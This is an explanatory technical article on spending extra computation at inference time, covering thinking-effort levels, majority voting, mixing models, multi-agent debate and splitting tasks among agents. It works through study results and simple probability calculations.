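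An effort level guides the model but does not cap its tokens. A separate limit caps the thinking and reply tokens together, and Anthropic advises setting it high at the upper effort levels. If a run reaches the limit while still thinking, it returns no answer, so a rising number of cut-off runs is a sign that the limit is too low.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models and found that they did not use much less computation on easy tasks. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Turning thinking off can also raise costs for agents. On tasks it could solve either way, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 model calls without thinking and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without thinking cost 4.6 times as much.

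Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra high effort led it to solve five new tasks, but it failed eight it had solved at high. However, each task ran only once, and a follow-up with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce.

If answers can be checked reliably, there is no need to pick a single effort level. Sun and colleagues started every task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first answer failed the check. For every model and benchmark, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort. The median saving was 41.5% on science questions, 25.3% on competition mathematics and 15.5% on software repair. On the command-line tasks, four of the eight models cost more this way. Some of the improvement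 in success comes from having a second attempt.

### How a majority vote works

A majority vote over runs of one model, also called self-consistency, works as follows:

1. Ask the same question several times in separate runs, with a temperature above 0 so that the runs can differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each run.
3. Convert equivalent answers to one form, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same.
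4. Return the most frequent answer, using a rule for ties and unreadable answers that was fixed in advance.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p in each of nine independent runs. The vote is right if at least five runs are right. The probability of exactly k correct runs is C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), and adding this up for k from 5 to 9 gives the vote's accuracy. For p = 0.6, the terms are 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which add up to 0.73. For p = 0.4, the sum is only 0.27, because voting favors the answer the model gives more often, even when that answer is wrong.

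| Chance of being right in one run | Vote of 3 | Vote of 9 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, meaning that once p is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the others. This is a good approximation for separate runs of one model on one question, but a poor one for a whole benchmark, because p varies from question to question.

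An average accuracy above one half does not guarantee that voting will help. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half has an average accuracy of 60%. A majority vote over nine answers raises accuracy on the first half to 99.9% but lowers it on the second to 10%, so the average falls to 55%.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority (*CITE*, 2026). For example, if the correct answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% each, more runs make the correct answer more likely to win. But if a single wrong answer comes up the other 60% of the time, more runs reduce the correct answer's chance of winning.

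*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It compared a single run with a vote over 64 runs, using two older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it was less accurate than a single run on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The averages still rose because the gains were larger than the losses, though on fewer questions. Both models answer most of these questions correctly less than half the time, so voting should do harm on fewer questions with a stronger model.

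### Stopping early and weighting the votes

A vote can stop as soon as the remaining runs cannot change the result. With nine runs and two possible answers, this happens when one answer has five votes. On a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, the vote ends after 5.6 runs on average, and at 60% it ends after 7.4.

Other rules save more but accept some risk of a different result. One rule compared in *BARS* (2026) stops when the last few answers all agree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes another, which uses the vote counts of the top two answers to estimate how likely the leader is to stay ahead. At four votes to none, the estimate is 97%, so a 95% threshold would end the vote. The rule also works alongside a check that compares a solution reasoned in words with one written as a program and treats agreement between them as a further reason to stop.

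*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) combines the vote counts with the model's confidence in each answer to decide when to stop. Across five benchmarks, this cut the average number of runs from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. But the statistical guarantees for early stopping usually concern which answer the model gives most often, and that answer can still be wrong.

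Early agreement between runs does not reliably show that an answer is correct. Bahuguna accepted the leading answer if at least six of the first eight runs agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64 runs. This method used about a third fewer runs than always taking 64 but was no more accurate. Among the questions with the most agreement, Llama-3-8B's leading answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

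A vote can give more weight to confident runs. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, collected 128 runs of a small Qwen model on each of 12,032 exam questions and split them into 16 groups. A group whose runs agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This method reached 42.2% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for a simple majority vote among the groups. The model's own estimate of whether it was right was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

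Bahuguna found a likely reason why weighting votes gains so little. He measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option over the others. Strong preferences were somewhat more common among correct answers across all the questions, but not when he compared runs on the same question, as a weighted vote does. A plain count is the better default unless a test on labelled questions shows that weights help.

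### Why adding different models often disappoints

If every run of one model makes the same mistake, a different model might avoid it. But voting among models helps only if they fail on different questions, and they often fail on the same ones.

A simple formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows the effect. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors on yes-or-no judgements, the probability that both are wrong is

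p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. They would both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors were independent, and 9.8% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open-weight models, using probes to read each model's judgement of a claim. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose slightly. Better models help more than more varied ones. In the example above, halving both error rates would reduce joint errors from 9.8% to 4.2%, while the same fall in correlation would reduce them only to 8.2%.

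For larger groups, the important number is the co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that a method that returns one of the models' answers cannot have accuracy above 1 − β, because when every model is wrong, so is every answer the method could return. The same argument gives the pass@k limit on repeated runs. The limit does not apply to a method that writes a new answer.

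Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All the models missed the same 5.2% of the questions. This estimate comes from only 17 missed questions, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so choosing a model perfectly for each question would have added 11.2 points.

A router is a program that chooses which model should answer each question. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models, where the best single model scored 92.3% and perfect routing would have reached 96.7%. A simple text classifier captured about 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero. Two stronger classifiers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths and sent every question to the best single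 model. The text of a question seems to carry little information about which model will get it right.

Voting among different models can give worse results than using the best one alone. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower on an easier set of questions and 10 points lower on a harder one, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the three models were of similar quality, they beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points on the harder set, but their advantage on MATH-500 was too small to distinguish from chance.

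Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same problem outside mathematics. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it offers some protection to a user who doesn't know which model is best.

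At least one model was right on 98.4% of these questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers, but the figure is weak evidence of that. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Chen's results on 79 science questions show how much the format matters. In multiple-choice form, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong, but there were 10 when Chen removed the options.

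Before building a router or a mixed vote, a developer can run the candidate models on a few hundred graded questions. The most that choosing among their answers could add to accuracy is the best model's error rate minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions every model gets wrong. If that gain wouldn't justify the extra cost, the best single model is the better choice.

### When to use a vote

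Voting over several runs of one model is the right first choice when answers are short and cannot be checked, and the model is correct in most runs on most questions. If the answers can be checked, only one run needs to be correct, and using a verifier to select it will usually work better than voting.

Voting over nine runs costs about nine times as much as a single run, but the runs can happen at the same time, so the wait is only as long as the slowest one. To choose the number of runs, a developer can collect nine runs per question on questions with known answers, then use them to calculate the accuracy of voting over three, five and nine answers. The developer should report the average and the questions that voting made worse, along with the results of a single run with more thinking at a similar cost. Keeping the vote counts also helps, since a close vote can be a reason for the system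 to abstain.

Voting on free text is harder because two correct answers rarely use the same words. The simplest solution is to ask for the decisive part in a fixed form, such as an amount, a date or the number of a legal article, and vote on that. If this isn't possible, a second model can group answers that mean the same thing, and the system returns one from the largest group. Sakai and colleagues describe another option, universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all its answers and picks the one most consistent with the rest. The last two options rely on a model's judgement, so a person should check a sample of the groups or choices.

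Agreement between answers is a weaker sign of correctness when the individual answers are poor. On Manrique and colleagues' free-text legal questions, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones. For answers like these, checking each citation against the law is a better use of resources than collecting more answers.

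## Letting several models debate an answer

A majority vote counts only final answers, so if two runs contain the same mistake and a third contains a sound derivation, the vote selects the wrong answer. Debate is meant to use the reasoning as well.

### The procedure

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard form in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They reported gains over single answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. The procedure has four steps:

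1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. The software shows each agent its own answer and the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, and asks for a revised answer.
3. The software repeats step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. A majority vote over the last answers decides the result.

An exchange is one pass through step 2. Counting exchanges is less ambiguous than counting "rounds", because published counts of rounds sometimes include the first answers and sometimes don't. With five agents, a debate with two exchanges takes 15 model calls, while a vote over the first answers takes five.

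Two invented examples show what a debate between models can do. In the first, the models have to find the final price after a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The correct answer is $80.

In the first example, agents A and B add the percentages, get a 5% rise and answer $84. Agent C writes: "25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 20% of 100 is 20, which makes 80." A and B then redo the calculation in two steps and change their answer to $80.

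In the second, A and B first answer $80. C answers $84 and writes, "Both percentages apply to the same item, so they combine to a 5% rise." B replies that C is correct about combining them and changes its answer to $84.

| Example | Stage | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | First answers | $84 | $84 | $80 | $84 |
| Repair | After one exchange | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
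| Giving way | First answers | $80 | $80 | $84 | $80 |
| Giving way | After one exchange | $80 | $84 | $84 | $84 |

Debate is worth its cost only if repairs outnumber losses by more than the same computation would gain elsewhere.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and picking the more helpful of two replies. A vote over the five first answers scored higher on average than the best form of debate and took a third as many model calls. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

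For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from two sets of arithmetic problems. On one of them, the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other five sets, the debate did slightly better, averaging 70.3% to the vote's 69.1%, but it made three times as many calls.

The same study suggests why earlier work found debate superior. Software has to extract a final answer from each agent's text, and it can miss a correct one. Using the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics problems and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to put their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

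A fairer test compares debate with a majority vote over as many answers as the debate generates. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did this with 23 open-weight models, nearly all of them with 35 billion parameters or fewer. They chose small models because these still make enough mistakes on standard tests for an improvement to show. They compared a two-exchange debate among three copies of each model, which takes nine calls, with a majority vote over nine independent answers.

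| Task | One answer | Debate, nine calls | Vote, nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The only statistically significant difference was on common sense, where the vote did better. The debates also took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, so nearly all the extra tokens came from agents reading each other's answers.

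The first exchange produced most of the benefit. In ten teams of mixed models, a vote over the three initial answers scored 84.6%. The score was 87.2% after one exchange, 87.4% after two, and 87.0% after four.

Debate also has a technical weakness that can be mistaken for bad reasoning. The transcript grows with every exchange, and when it fills the model's context window, the agent returns an empty answer that counts as wrong. This happened to five long-thinking models in Ferreira and colleagues' first runs. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 24% on a set of hard science questions with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token window. In one comparison across the whole pool, larger windows reduced debate's gap behind voting from 1.8 points to 0.1.

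A limit on reply length favored debate on the hard science questions, where debate at first scored 3.2 points higher than voting. The software had capped some models' replies at 4,096 tokens, which cut off independent answers in the middle of a derivation, while debating agents could finish sooner by building on a peer's answer. With a higher cap, debate scored 0.6 points lower than voting, a difference within the margin of error.

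### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion among identical agents might not help. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If the correct answer has weight α₁ and the weights sum to S, the agent is right with probability p = α₁ / S.

In an exchange, the agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. If c of the n agents gave the correct answer, the new probability is

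p′ = (α₁ + c) / (S + n).

When every agent has the same probability p of being right, the expected value of c is np. Since α₁ equals pS, the expected new probability is

E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The agents' accuracy during a debate is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may move the agents toward the truth or away from it, but over many debates, debating doesn't change their average accuracy.

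Suppose five agents choose between two possible answers, with weights of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each agent is right with probability 0.6. After the agents exchange answers, this probability rises to 0.7 if four of the first answers were correct and falls to 0.5 if only two were. A vote over the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. A vote after one exchange is right 66.7% of the time, because the second answers all depend on the same five first answers, which makes the agents' errors correlated.

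The proof covers identical agents that all see one another's answers. Its strongest assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the arguments behind them, so a careful derivation influences them no more than an unsupported answer.

### Do agents weigh the arguments?

Choi and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the theorem. After the first exchange, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed on most sets, but the first exchange itself could change it a lot. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B was right 81.4% of the time alone, while the debating agents averaged only 54.0% after one exchange, a drop the theorem does not predict.

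*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests more directly whether the arguments matter. Teams of ten identical agents went through two rounds of revision under three conditions. In debate, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the second condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems instead. In the third, it saw only its own previous answer. All three conditions ended in a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school mathematics problems, and from hard subjects in the MMLU exam collection.

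| Questions | Model | One answer | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| MMLU | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
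| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate scored below revising alone in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It beat unrelated reasoning in only one row. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens as revising alone. For these small models, relevant arguments from peers were no more useful than irrelevant ones. The unrelated reasoning consisted of coherent solutions, so it may have helped a little by showing how to set out a calculation.

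Other evidence suggests that agents do more than count votes. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, 7.6% of the agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, whereas a martingale would have equal numbers. Agents could produce that surplus by following the majority without weighing arguments, if the majority is usually right. But they would then never overturn a wrong majority, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9% of wrong initial majorities, while mixed teams overturned 63.7%. Some of these reversals may have come from agents simply trying the question again.

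The counting model is too simple, because agents do correct errors during debate. But its practical prediction is fairly accurate, since nine independent answers help about as much as those corrections.

### How agents conform

When agents adopt their peers' answers regardless of merit, the team can look more certain without becoming more accurate. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agreement among Qwen agents on the MMLU questions was 81.7% when they revised alone and 90.1% when they debated, but accuracy was 6 points lower with debate. At least one debating agent still had the correct answer at the end on 74.3% of the questions, but the vote selected it on only 60.7%.

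Agents conformed even when they saw only a few peers' answers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents gave the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time when they saw two peers and 73.4% when they saw nine. These rates overstate conformity because they also count agents that already had the right answer and matched a correct majority. The order of the answers also mattered. The software listed peers from most to least confident, and agents leaned toward the first peer's answer.

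Ministral failed differently. On GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned a correct answer 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' responses. Agreement within the team also fell, from 55.2% when agents revised alone to 42.3%, whereas conformity would have raised it. The additional text seems to have disrupted the model's own calculation, which would also explain why it did poorly when given unrelated reasoning.

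### Personas and mixed teams

Developers often try to prevent conformity by making the agents different. The easiest way is to assign each one a persona, such as a meticulous analyst or a skeptic. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 100 personas and, for each model, chose the three whose descriptions differed most in the model's internal representation. Debates with these personas scored 2.7 points lower on school mathematics and 4.4 points lower on common sense than debates without them.

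Teams of three nearly identical personas lost 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common sense, more than teams that mixed personas such as a Zen master and an accountant. The loss therefore came from having a persona at all, rather than from different personas failing to follow each other's arguments, and variety recovered part of it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role uses capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. The penalty shrank as models became more capable, which fits that explanation.

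Personas that match the subject may do better. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents roles such as doctor and psychologist for a medical exam. Debate reached 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote among the same personas. The exam had 272 questions, so the difference is five answers.

The case for debate is stronger when the models differ, although models from different companies still share many errors. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, with nearly the same gap on a second set of questions. Teams of three strong models gained 0.4 points from debating. The worst result was a loss of 2.9 points, for a team of one middling and two weak models.

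Debate between a strong and a weak model can make the strong model's answers worse. In *MADIAVE*, a study of how models infer product details from pictures and descriptions, Huang and Caragea (2025) paired stronger and weaker models. The weaker model corrected many of its answers, but the stronger one often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. If the better model is already known, using it alone avoids this problem.

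### Where debate has done better

Huang and Caragea also report one of the few wins for debate over voting with an equal number of calls, but the two methods practically tied. Two GPT-4o agents that answered and then debated for four exchanges scored 86.8%, against 86.7% for a vote over ten runs. The 87.9% reported for debate combines the best result for each product category across different numbers of exchanges. A single exchange did better than four, scoring 87.4% with only four calls. That is about 12 more correct answers than the vote on 1,610 products, which is encouraging but not conclusive, since the best length of debate was known only after the test.

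Changing how agents revise can help more than adding exchanges. Choi and colleagues tried a rule that keeps an agent's answer fixed as soon as it is correct. This raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five exchanges, well above the plain vote, but the rule requires the answer key. They also tried two practical substitutes, one that let agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority and one that made them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. With two exchanges, both raised debate from about 73% to 76.3%, just short of the plain vote's 76.9%.

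*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores past debates and records which agents were right. In a new debate, it retrieves similar cases and shows them to the agents. It also labels a peer's answer "high confidence" or "low confidence" according to how often that agent was right in those cases. When the agents largely agree, the system looks for more varied cases, since the consensus may be mistaken.

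| Model | Vote | Plain debate | Debate with memory and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |

These are averages over four sets of questions, with the same budget for the vote and the debate. The confidence labels made agents less likely to abandon correct answers. On engineering questions that most Qwen2.5-7B agents initially got wrong, agents with a correct answer abandoned it in 25.5% of exchanges with the labels and 41.0% without them.

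The method needs past questions with known outcomes, which the vote did not use. On Qwen3-8B, even plain debate beat the vote by 6.5 points, and by 15 on hard mathematics. This may be a real advantage of debate, but it also resembles the lead that Ferreira and colleagues traced to a cap on reply length, which affected models of the same family. Adding memory and labels to plain debate improved the Qwen3-8B result by only 0.9 points.

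### Stronger models

The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from small models, but two studies tested larger ones. Choi and colleagues tested three GPT-4 agents on four sets of questions. Debate with one exchange scored within a percentage point of the vote on each set, and further exchanges did not help. In Huang and Caragea's study, one exchange raised the reasoning model o1 from 86.3% to 87.5%, but they ran the matching vote only for GPT-4o, not for o1. None of these larger models is a current frontier model.

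*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether models change their minds. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions of opinion about politics and society. Some groups consisted of models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and others mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with open-weight models. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement with each other's arguments in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. Yet at least 92% of final choices were the same as the initial ones.

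Opinion questions have no correct answers, so this stability could be good or bad. But it shows that lively disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that agents are reconsidering their positions. Telling agents to be more critical may change little besides the tone of the debate.

Debate between copies of one of the best models may also correct few errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Humanity's First Exam were nearly all consistent. On such questions, every copy would start the debate with a wrong answer, and one would have to find the error without a correct answer to learn from. Unlike a vote, debate can in principle produce an answer that no agent gave at first, but the studies above give little sign that this happens often.

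### When to try debate

Disagreement among the first answers is a reasonable trigger for debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama and Ministral, on questions that require combining several facts. It compared a vote over three answers with a debate between two agents and a moderator. When all three answers differed, debate corrected 16 of Llama's answers and made 2 correct ones wrong. For Ministral, it corrected 14 and made 9 wrong. When at least two answers agreed, debate did more harm than good for both models.

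Starting a debate only when all three answers differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains were within the margin of error. This rule also skips many questions where debate helps. Of the 47 questions on which debate corrected Llama's vote, 17 had a unanimous wrong answer. And when all three answers differ, a vote has no majority, so drawing more answers or using more thinking effort might have helped as much as debating, but the study tested neither.

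Debate has a clearer purpose when participants hold different information than when copies of one model all read the same question. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped a judge model answer questions about an article that only the debaters could see.

A trial should start with two or three agents and one exchange. Debate should beat the usual baselines, which are a single run with more thinking effort and a vote at a matched budget, and it should also beat the same agents revising alone and then voting. The vote is much harder to beat when its budget is matched by tokens rather than by calls. At Ferreira and colleagues' ratio of 3.4, a nine-call debate uses about as many tokens as 30 independent answers.

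The developer should also save every agent's answer after every exchange, because the final vote hides conformity. On questions with known answers, the records can reveal several problems:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but accuracy does not | Agents follow the majority | Fewer exchanges, or a vote over the first answers |
| Correct agents switch to wrong answers more often than when they revise alone | Peers' reasoning misleads or distracts them | Shorter summaries of peers' reasoning, or revising alone |
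| Agents tend to adopt the answer listed first | The order of answers influences them | A random order for each agent |
| The stronger model's accuracy falls | A weaker agent pulls it off course | The stronger model alone |
| Empty or cut-off replies in later exchanges | The transcript or reply has reached a limit | A larger context window or reply limit |

Agents may agree after a debate only because they have read each other's answers. A system that abstains on close votes should therefore count the votes before the agents exchange answers.

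## Dividing a task among several agents

Agents in a debate all work on the whole question, but a team can instead split it into parts. To assess a merger, for example, one agent could read the company's regulatory filings, a second could follow the news and a third could estimate the effect on operations. Each agent has less to read, but the team depends on the messages agents send each other to share their findings.

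### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to organise a team of agents. The last column shows how many more turns each took than a single agent in the experiments.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Who produces the result | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; each agent works alone | A program joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
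| Centralised | A coordinating agent and each worker | The coordinator, which assigns subtasks and checks the results | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents, by consensus after several rounds of debate | 263% |
| Hybrid | The coordinator and workers, plus some workers with each other | The coordinator | 515% |

The independent arrangement differs from a majority vote, because nothing picks the most common answer or removes the odd one out.

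### What gets lost between agents

A single agent has its whole history in one context. In a team, an agent that has read fifty pages may pass on only one paragraph, and it has to guess what the next agent will need. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of faulty handoff: a data gap (a fact is missing), referential drift (a phrase such as "the account" comes to mean a different account), signal corruption (the content changes on the way) and a capability gap (the receiver can't do what the message asks).

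*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of agents failing to share information. One agent had the information that a service used phone numbers as login names but did not pass it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it either, and kept trying to log in with the wrong name.

In theory, a single agent that makes perfect use of a long context should do at least as well as a team with the same budget, because a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The argument for dividing a task is that real models use long contexts imperfectly.

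### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of completing the task rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%.

This calculation assumes that every step has to succeed, that steps fail independently, that the check never spoils a correct step and that every error it catches gets repaired. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula that drops the last assumption. If a step fails with probability e, the check catches a share q of the failures, and a retry fails with probability r, the remaining error rate is

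e(1 − q) + eqr.

Retries often fail, because a step that went wrong once is probably hard. If half of retries fail, the error rate per step is 1.2% and the task succeeds only 79% of the time. The result is the same if every repair works but the checker shares half of the worker's blind spots, since it then catches 40% of errors instead of 80%. Assuming that steps fail independently can also make the estimate too pessimistic. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 completed chains of 20 requests at about twice the rate obtained by multiplying the success rates of the individual requests.

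The calculation also keeps the error rate constant, although it often rises as an agent's context fills up. Anchan and Sen weigh this rise against the cost of handoffs. In their example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent makes an error on about 1% of transactions, each transaction already in the context adds about 0.2 percentage points to that rate, and each handoff adds a 2% risk of failure. With these invented figures, their formulas give the following chances of finishing without an error:

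| Transactions | One agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |

For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/d), where h is the risk added by each handoff and d is how much the error rate rises with each step. In this example, h is 0.02 and d is 0.002, so the best number is about 4.5. If the error rate does not rise with context, d is zero and one agent should do the whole task.

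Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how much one language model's performance declined as its context grew and how much was lost at handoffs, and predicted that splitting the task would help from about 10 transactions. Chains of agents that handled five transactions each beat a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and their success rates came within 9 percentage points of the predictions. The test included nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so it did not show where splitting starts to help. It also covered only one task and one language model.

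The model helps explain why published results conflict. Anchan and Sen cite a system that solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each agent a single step and voting on every move. Each agent needed only the current state of the puzzle, so handoffs lost almost no information. They also cite a study in which a majority vote beat six automatically designed teams in almost every comparison, often at less than a tenth of the cost. In the same study, a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task from 57.0 to 96.5.

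Much of this benefit comes from fresh contexts, which a single agent can also get by writing a summary, clearing its context and continuing from the summary. This has the same drawbacks as handing work to another agent.

### The largest comparison

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements used the same prompts and tools, and each system had an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The changes below are relative to a single agent's success rate, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

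| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and arrangements, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

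The transcripts suggest why finance and planning had such different results. A financial question splits into filings, news and operations, which agents can research at the same time. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to handle the inventory and a third to craft the item. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

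Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These widely repeated figures estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Failure rates differed far less. Averaged over the benchmarks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. Teams with central checks still did better than teams without them, but the amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

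### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and how the agents are arranged. According to the equation, adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination still adds overhead.

On the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 points. The term in the equation that produces the threshold also lost statistical significance when the analysis accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

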